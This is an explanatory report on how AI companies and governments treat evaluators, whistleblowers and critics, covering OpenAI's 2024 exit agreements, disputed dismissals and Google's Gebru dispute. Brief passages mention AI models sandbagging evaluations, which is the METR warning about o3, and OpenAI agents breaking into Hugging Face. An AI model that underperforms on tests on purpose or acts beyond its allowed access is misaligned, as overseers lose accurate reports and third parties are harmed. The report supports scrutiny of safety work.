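# How AI developers and governments handle external auditors, whistleblowers and critics of safety programmes

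## Who checks AI safety programmes, and what they need to do it

An AI safety programme is the set of rules, tests and reviews an organisation uses to try to keep an AI system from doing serious harm. The programmes with the most at stake belong to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies plan for criminals who use a model to break into computer networks or to work on a biological weapon, thieves who copy the model itself, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them. Governments also have safety programmes because they test, regulate and use AI.

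AI developers mostly write, carry out and report on their own safety programmes. The people who try to check this work include auditors who are invited in under contract, employees who have seen something go wrong, and critics with no formal role who can only read and publish. How developers and governments treat these people largely determines how much outsiders can know about whether the programmes work.

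### What there is to check

A developer's safety programme usually starts from risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding a model back. Around the time of its GPT-4o model, OpenAI promised not to release any model that scored above "Medium" on its risk scale until safeguards had brought the score back down. Companies determine the score by testing the model before release. More than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o. The company publishes the results in a system card, a public document about the model. OpenAI's cards describe a model's capabilities and risks, what outside testers found and which safeguards the company added. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue at greater length about how serious a particular danger is.

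According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. The company had also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

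OpenAI also writes the rules that it tests against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its thresholds. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face that summer, and its model Astra had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. Revising the rules after an accident may well be responsible, but it also means that the thresholds can change while someone is testing against them.

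Testing institutes are the government bodies closest to the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, puts the UK's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. CAISI has also looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, in a joint project that OpenAI described. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has shared guidance such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

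Developers take part in this testing voluntarily, though a regulator can require cooperation. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after its release and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

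### Evaluators, whistleblowers and critics

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, usually under contract. They depend on the access the developer gives them. METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 model and warned that the test set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR also had limited information about the model, so a low score could have meant either that o3 lacked an ability or that it had underperformed on purpose. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cites METR's warning in arguing for deeper access.

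People often call all such work auditing, but the word has a narrower meaning. An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation around it. An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and the auditor has to be independent of the developer. Finding out whether a model can write a working cyberattack is an evaluation. Finding out whether the company obeyed its own release rule once it knew the answer is an audit. Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, nobody was yet doing frontier AI audits in the full sense they have in mind. They do count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments like these. They have an interest in there being more of them, and also first-hand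 knowledge of how little evaluators get to see.)

Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to a manager, an authority or the public. They start with the access that evaluators lack, but they need protection. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little computing power into his team's problem, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do.

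Leike was already leaving, but an employee who wants to stay risks retaliation, which means dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of pay or access, or any other harm that an organisation imposes because someone reported or criticised it. The two sides often disagree about the organisation's motive. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and the researchers called this a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

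Critics do not need a company's permission to publish, and they depend on that freedom. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, for instance, grade companies' published safety frameworks. Because they work mostly from public documents, they may never find out that a company with a well-written framework has poor safety practices. Critics who want to test a product themselves sometimes have to break its terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules, would let them test openly.

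People move between these roles. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI until he resigned in 2024. He left partly to have "more of an ability to publish freely", he wrote in a post quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

Two kinds of contract affect all of them. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a company, even with public facts. An evaluator can do useful work under a non-disclosure agreement, depending on how much the company defines as confidential. It's hard to see how anyone could report honestly under a non-disparagement agreement, because it forbids critical conclusions.

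### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

How much a piece of scrutiny is worth depends on the terms under which someone carried it out:

1. Who chooses the scrutineer?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the scrutineer see?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What protects the scrutineer from retaliation?
6. Who must respond to the findings?

Developers currently decide most of who evaluates their models and on what terms. Companies invite their own testers, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as something for its member firms to use "where appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, and never makes it conditional on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation, but doing so is expensive.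 Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even the lightest audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. Most get only black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that some sandbagging may show up only in those workings. White-box access extends to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. To answer questions about the company itself, evaluators need training records, logs, minutes and conversations with staff. The level of access limits what evaluators can conclude when they find nothing. Three weeks of questions and answers may turn up no dangerous ability in one model, but they can't rule out that the company has a more dangerous one.

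Editorial control is the power to decide what a report on the developer says and whether it appears. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside a developer to keep full editorial control. It would allow specified confidential material to be redacted before publication, but only for a limited time and to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, for ordinary testing before release, give the company much more control by requiring testers to submit their work for written approval before they publish.

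Developers can also retaliate against evaluators, by suing them or by not inviting them back, so the signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering report.

A finding also changes little unless someone is required to respond to it. When outside reviewers criticised OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous its gpt-oss model could become in the wrong hands, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers could at least see where the two sides differed. But OpenAI adopted this procedure voluntarily and could stop following it.

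### The case for keeping outsiders out

Developers have serious reasons for restricting scrutiny, and Brundage and colleagues accept many of them, though they want far more scrutiny. Training methods, data and internal tools are trade secrets that are expensive to develop and, in some cases, easy to copy from a good description. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate frontier models, so the same one may examine OpenAI's unreleased model one month and Anthropic's the next. Even a scrupulous tester who keeps every document secure will remember what she saw at the first company while she advises the second.

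Some findings are dangerous to share. A report that explains exactly how a tester got a model to help with a pathogen is also a set of instructions for doing it, and in biology even the test questions and answer key may contain information that nobody should circulate. Privacy law and export controls can also stop a company from sharing material that it is willing to share.

The main concern about giving evaluators access to model weights is theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot reverse the loss. Each additional person, laptop or network connection with access gives thieves another way to reach the weights. A company that gives evaluators this access may therefore increase one of the risks it wants them to assess.

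The remaining argument is about trust, and it's probably the one people outside companies underrate most. Researchers write frankly about a model's failures when they expect colleagues to keep the discussion private. If confidential material gets out, they may write less down, and the company will be more hesitant to let in the next evaluator. A leak in the name of safety could therefore leave outsiders knowing less a year later. OpenAI appealed to trust when it defended the October 2026 dismissals, citing a "significant breach", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

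Trade secrets and pathogen recipes are good reasons to keep something out of a published report, but weaker reasons to keep it from an evaluator who has signed a contract. Companies routinely show comparable secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their networks. The worries about rivals and stolen weights do bear on who gets access, but Brundage and colleagues describe precautions that other industries already use, such as having auditors work on company premises or splitting the job so that no one auditor sees everything.

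### The case against letting the developer decide

AI developers want to release their models before their rivals do, but they also decide whether those models are safe to release. When a developer picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator takes on some of this conflict of interest. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the evaluator's next contract still might depend on it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the American company whose accounting scandal led to stricter rules for auditors. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit would have put both fees at risk.

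Selective disclosure may be harder to catch than a lie. A company can truthfully answer every question about the model it has offered for testing and not mention another one. It can publish the flattering results and call the rest confidential. Readers can't tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one because they can't see what was removed. An independent reviewer can, if the company lets them read the full version. METR did this with one safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

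Silence among staff is another harm, and it can arise without any threat. Psychologists call it groupthink when members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves, and Brundage and colleagues list it among the reasons for bringing in outsiders. Staff who see a colleague punished, or think they have, may also stay quiet out of fear. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, KJZZ reported. Such claims are hard to test because the evidence would be warnings that people decided not to give.

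### Suppression and narrowing

Open suppression means punishing someone for scrutiny, or threatening to, by dismissing them or taking them to court. Such cases can usually be traced to a date and a named person, though the two sides give conflicting accounts of the motive. Narrowing is less visible. The organisation allows the scrutiny but limits what it can reveal, by confining it to one model and a few dangers, granting access late, or reserving the right to approve what the evaluator publishes.

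Of the things external testers need, time is the simplest to cut. Testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 and only days with o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. The newspaper's sources, who were involved in the testing, said that it had become less thorough and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. If so, the tests may have been weakened without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues list more mundane obstacles with much the same effect, including tight limits on how many queries an evaluator may send, models that change halfway through a test, and weaker versions that a provider substitutes without notice when its servers are busy.

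Limits on evaluators are hard to judge because every arrangement needs some, and the same clause can be used to protect a secret or bury a finding. It matters a good deal whether the evaluator may talk about the limit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms from November 2026 for Apollo Research, an evaluator working inside OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose when OpenAI declines to attest. The custom in financial auditing is stricter, because auditors count missing evidence against a client who withholds it without good reason. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.

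## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, and how staff who speak out have been treated since

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The promise came with a non-disclosure agreement so broad that former employees would break it just by acknowledging that it existed, which helps to explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it. The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described an agreement she had seen.

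### How the agreements worked

OpenAI staff often receive most of their pay as equity, a share in the company's ownership. Equity vests on a schedule set in the contract, and employees think of vested equity as wages already earned. Non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies there rarely threaten to take back vested equity.

Former employees later gave Vox hundreds of pages of exit documents. With these it is possible to follow the procedure step by step:

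1. A departing employee received a termination letter and a separation agreement, which included the promises of silence.
2. Anyone with vested equity had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep it. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days.
3. Employees who asked for more time met resistance. An OpenAI representative warned one of them that not signing could affect his or her equity.
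4. One former employee still refused and took legal advice. OpenAI then told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasions on which a private company lets staff sell their shares.

The last threat, exclusion from tender offers, could have had much the same effect as cancelling the equity. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so a person barred from every tender offer might never be able to sell them. The founding documents of the company that holds the equity also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its discretion. Most leavers signed, and in return they kept what they already owned.

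Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had joined the company as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and resigned two years later because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo guessed that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Signing would have let him keep the equity but barred him from publicly criticising OpenAI for life, so he risked losing the equity to stay free to criticise the company. He still could not disclose company secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining continued to apply.

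It's not entirely clear that Kokotajlo ever lost his equity. Piper reported that he had to surrender it, while OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's. He probably left believing that the money was gone, and OpenAI probably never carried out the threat. The threat could still work on other leavers, because they had to decide whether to sign within days or weeks and could not know that OpenAI wouldn't go through with it.

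### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised the day after the story appeared. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that the executives had signed. Altman had signed the founding documents of the equity company in April 2023, and Kwon had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this to suggest that Altman did know. Altman's signature shows that he approved the documents, but chief executives sign many documents and he may not have read every clause. Kwon's account is harder to reconcile with his signature, because the letter he signed was short and contained the threat.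 When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

OpenAI dropped most of the terms within a week. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual. It was vaguer about tender offers, saying that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change.

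Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Under the old exit terms, anyone who had signed would have risked losing their equity by joining the brief.

### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's concessions mostly concerned public criticism. They left open whether its contracts had kept staff from talking to the government, which could be illegal. In July 2024 lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, about a complaint they had filed. The complaint is confidential, but the lawyers summarised the letter's allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal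 Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

The lawyers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said staff also had to keep the agreements secret, which would have made it hard for a regulator to learn that the clauses existed, and had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights.

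OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had updated its documents. In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose something to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. An honest answer to that second question would have shown whether the consent rule had stopped anyone. His staff had already asked for records twice in July, and OpenAI had not provided them by the time of the letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not announced an outcome, so the allegations remain the whistleblowers' account.

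### The "Right to Warn" letter

A month before the letter to the SEC, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have to share very little of it, so that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Existing whistleblower law gave them little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

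1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
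4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand goes furthest, but the signatories limited it. They agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try that first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

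Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The letter said that some signatories feared retaliation, and the pattern of signatures is consistent with that.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first demand before the letter appeared. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns, Press Herald reported. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited OpenAI with changing its exit terms but pointed out that it could still fire people and sue them for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The reporting policy that OpenAI later published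 is the easiest way to judge how far it accepted the other three demands. Google DeepMind had not published such a policy by January 2026, so outsiders can't judge its position in the same way.

### Who has published an internal reporting policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, began campaigning for the others to do the same. At that point, five of the six companies it addressed had published nothing, according to *Call on AI companies*. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their own company's policy, which would make them unlikely to use it.

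The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records the companies' answers that autumn. OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. By late January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

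Critics of OpenAI's first policy on reporting misconduct mainly objected that reports went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that this team would also defend the company if the employee later sued. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. A compliance team now runs the anonymous reporting line and coordinates the response. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may check on the employee again a month or so after closing the investigation.

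OpenAI's new policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" and handles the two differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of the company's AI safety rules, and a credible allegation leads to an investigation. A safety concern might be a model that behaves dangerously, a gap in testing, or a failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI states that its process for these concerns is not a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

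So an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can get the company to check that the right people considered the question. This is useful because a warning may not have reached anyone who could act on it. But if the right people heard the warning and released the model anyway, the procedure offers little more. AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy and no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

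Staff may also go to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy gives no general protection for going public, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. An appendix notes that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent. When it announced the policy, OpenAI said that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security and normal industry practice. The signatories' demands are therefore about half met. OpenAI has an anonymous channel and says that it cannot trace who uses it, but reports go to the company's own compliance team, not to an independent organisation. It has not accepted the fourth demand at all.

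AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI's largest remaining worry is whether an employee could enforce the policy's promise not to retaliate. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a company policy doesn't normally override the employment contract.

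AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure probably makes internal reporting look riskier than it is. If nearly everyone tries a manager first, nearly all victims of retaliation will have reported internally, even if doing so is no riskier than calling a regulator.

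### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. By his account, which the commentary *OpenAI #8* summarises, he had written a memo about what he considered terrible security at the company and got no response. After a serious security incident he shared the memo with board members, and OpenAI reprimanded him for it. He says the company then looked for a reason to get rid of him and settled on the alleged leak. He also says the material contained nothing non-public and that colleagues routinely shared such things. He had refused to sign the staff letter that called on the board to resign during its conflict with Altman in 2023, so he may have had enemies for reasons unrelated to security.

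The second case dates from January 2026, the same month in which OpenAI issued its longer policy. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, an "adult mode", and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on grounds of sex. She flatly denies it. (Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, and Koch leads AIWI.)

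In both disputes OpenAI gave a reason that would justify dismissal if it were true, and the employee had recently said something unwelcome. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because people at odds with their employer may also be more likely to break rules or attract complaints. It would help to know whether OpenAI had kept on other people who did the same things without criticising anyone, but only the company has those records. Sayidali and colleagues think the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to current staff. It also hurts an employer that acted properly, because the employer can't easily clear its name without publishing a personnel file.

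### Staff who spoke publicly in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on social media that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had grown more worried after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. One colleague wrote internally that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

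Others spoke up and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. None of them is publicly known to have suffered for it. Two years earlier, the OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously.

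These people took a smaller risk than Aschenbrenner or the safety executive, so their treatment doesn't show that the companies have become more tolerant, though perhaps they have. Coxon had already resigned, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss him. The others mostly gave opinions about the whole industry, which they could do without using confidential information or accusing a particular manager. Their bosses were saying similar things. That same week Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Supporting the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was probably safer still, because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

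One explanation for the contrast is that companies tolerate general alarm but punish people who object to specific decisions or talk to the wrong outsiders. Another is that OpenAI dismissed people for breaking rules and would have done so whatever their opinions. The known cases, including the October 2026 dismissals, fit both explanations. A better test would be an employee who used only public facts to accuse their own company of breaking a particular safety promise, and whom nobody accused of anything else. If several such employees kept their jobs and their prospects, the first explanation would look much weaker.

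Staff may also have kept quiet more from fear of how they would look than from fear of their employer. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that staff had long been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". If he's right, Coxon made it easier to speak by showing how many of his colleagues agreed with him, which could have happened without any change at the companies.

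## Critics without access: Google's ethics researchers, the NYU advertising study and OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics can get into trouble with a company without revealing any of its secrets. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the harm AI could do. Both left within three months of a dispute over one paper, which drew on published research.

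### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Large language models learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that training them uses a great deal of energy and that readers mistake their fluent output for understanding. It also argued that the training data was too large for anyone to document properly and biased towards dominant views. The paper reported no new experiments, and one academic who read the submitted version found it "middle of the road", according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). But Google had money at stake, because its search engine already used a language model called BERT, which the paper mentioned more than a dozen times.

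Gebru and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave different accounts of the internal review in emails that appear in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that Google needs two weeks to check a paper and got this one a day before the conference deadline. The paper was then approved and submitted before the reviewers had commented. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing, and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for feedback. Both accounts may be true, since she could have told colleagues months ahead and still handed in the final draft late. Dean had heard about the paper in October 2020 and told her that he would learn from reading it.

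In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, ordered her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it within about a week. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing objections, but told him to read it to Gebru and not to send it. By Gebru's account, it suggested no specific edits. The objections were that the paper was too bleak, that it handled topics "casually", and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Google later said that managers had held back details because they feared she would spread them around the company.

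Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, where she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them. Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects".

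Google has maintained that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. She had offered to resign, but only on certain conditions and at a later date. According to her team's letter of protest, quoted in Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*, she had asked to discuss the details after her holiday. In her reply, Kacholia also complained that the mailing-list email showed behaviour unfit for a Google manager, which an employer does not need to say when accepting a resignation. The reply therefore reads more like a dismissal, though Gebru's offer had given Google a chance to say she resigned.

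Dean also objected that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021 he told staff that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to Dastin and Dave's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). He probably meant an estimate, taken from earlier work, that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 50 times what an average person emits in a year. Gebru stood by the citation. An error of that size would be worth fixing, but authors normally respond to such criticism by revising their paper, whereas Google wanted this one withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted it.

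Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Mitchell criticised Google publicly and used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It accused her of the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", in a statement quoted by Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. She had joined the new union at Google's parent company, which had already worried that the lockout was retaliation, according to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021).

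Google's and Mitchell's accounts of what she did could both be true. An employee who wants to prove discrimination needs documents, which usually belong to the employer, so she may have to break a security rule to support her complaint. The employer can then dismiss her for breaking the rule.

The paper came out in March 2021 with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. Mitchell said Google had ordered her to remove her real name. In a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) also credited three of Gebru's colleagues who are not listed on the published version.

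### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's managers had also been intervening in other papers. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reported that, from about June 2020, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects. These included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this procedure.

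In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a bad light. One paper was about content recommendation software, which YouTube relies on. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead says such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and doesn't mention Google's products.

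Another of the three papers showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, described the lawyers' edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. By his account, they had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and removed references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no issue with the subject and had edited the paper because the authors used some legal terms inaccurately. That may explain why the word "breach" was removed, but it doesn't seem to explain the change to "concerns".

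That month, Google promised to change the process. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about a project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would require more input from lawyers and product teams. The new rules may have made objections easier to predict, but people with a commercial interest in the outcome kept at least as much influence as before.

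Some academics responded by distancing themselves from Google. The conference that had accepted Gebru's paper dropped the company as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from it. Founding editors of a new AI ethics journal instead wanted researchers in industry to disclose who had vetted their work. Such disclosure would at least have warned readers that managers had asked for a positive tone in the paper on recommendation software.

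### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

University researchers who study a company may need its data. Facebook, whose owner, now called Meta, also develops AI models, keeps a public archive of the political advertisements it carries. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) wanted a source that Facebook did not control. Their project, the Ad Observatory, offered Facebook users a browser plugin that showed the researchers which advertisements appeared on those users' pages, as Tech Newsday's *FTC Shuts Down Facebook’s Claim For Stopping NYU Research* (2021) describes.

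On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, including a lead engineer's. Fortune (2021) reported that the company also cut off the team's access to the archive. Closing the accounts did not switch off the plugin, which ran in volunteers' browsers, and the researchers said it was still sending them data.

Facebook said that it had acted to stop unauthorised scraping, the automated copying of data from a website, and to protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order settled claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that Facebook had misled users about privacy. Facebook had reason to worry about outsiders collecting data, having agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app.

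But the order did not require Facebook to ban anyone. Facebook soon told Wired that the researchers had broken privacy rules that the company wrote in response to the order, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. This is a much weaker excuse, because a company can make exceptions to its own rules.

Within two days, Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, published a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) called the company's original claim inaccurate and pointed out that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". He also complained that Facebook had not warned the FTC, although the company's top lawyer had promised "timely, transparent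 communication" a week earlier.

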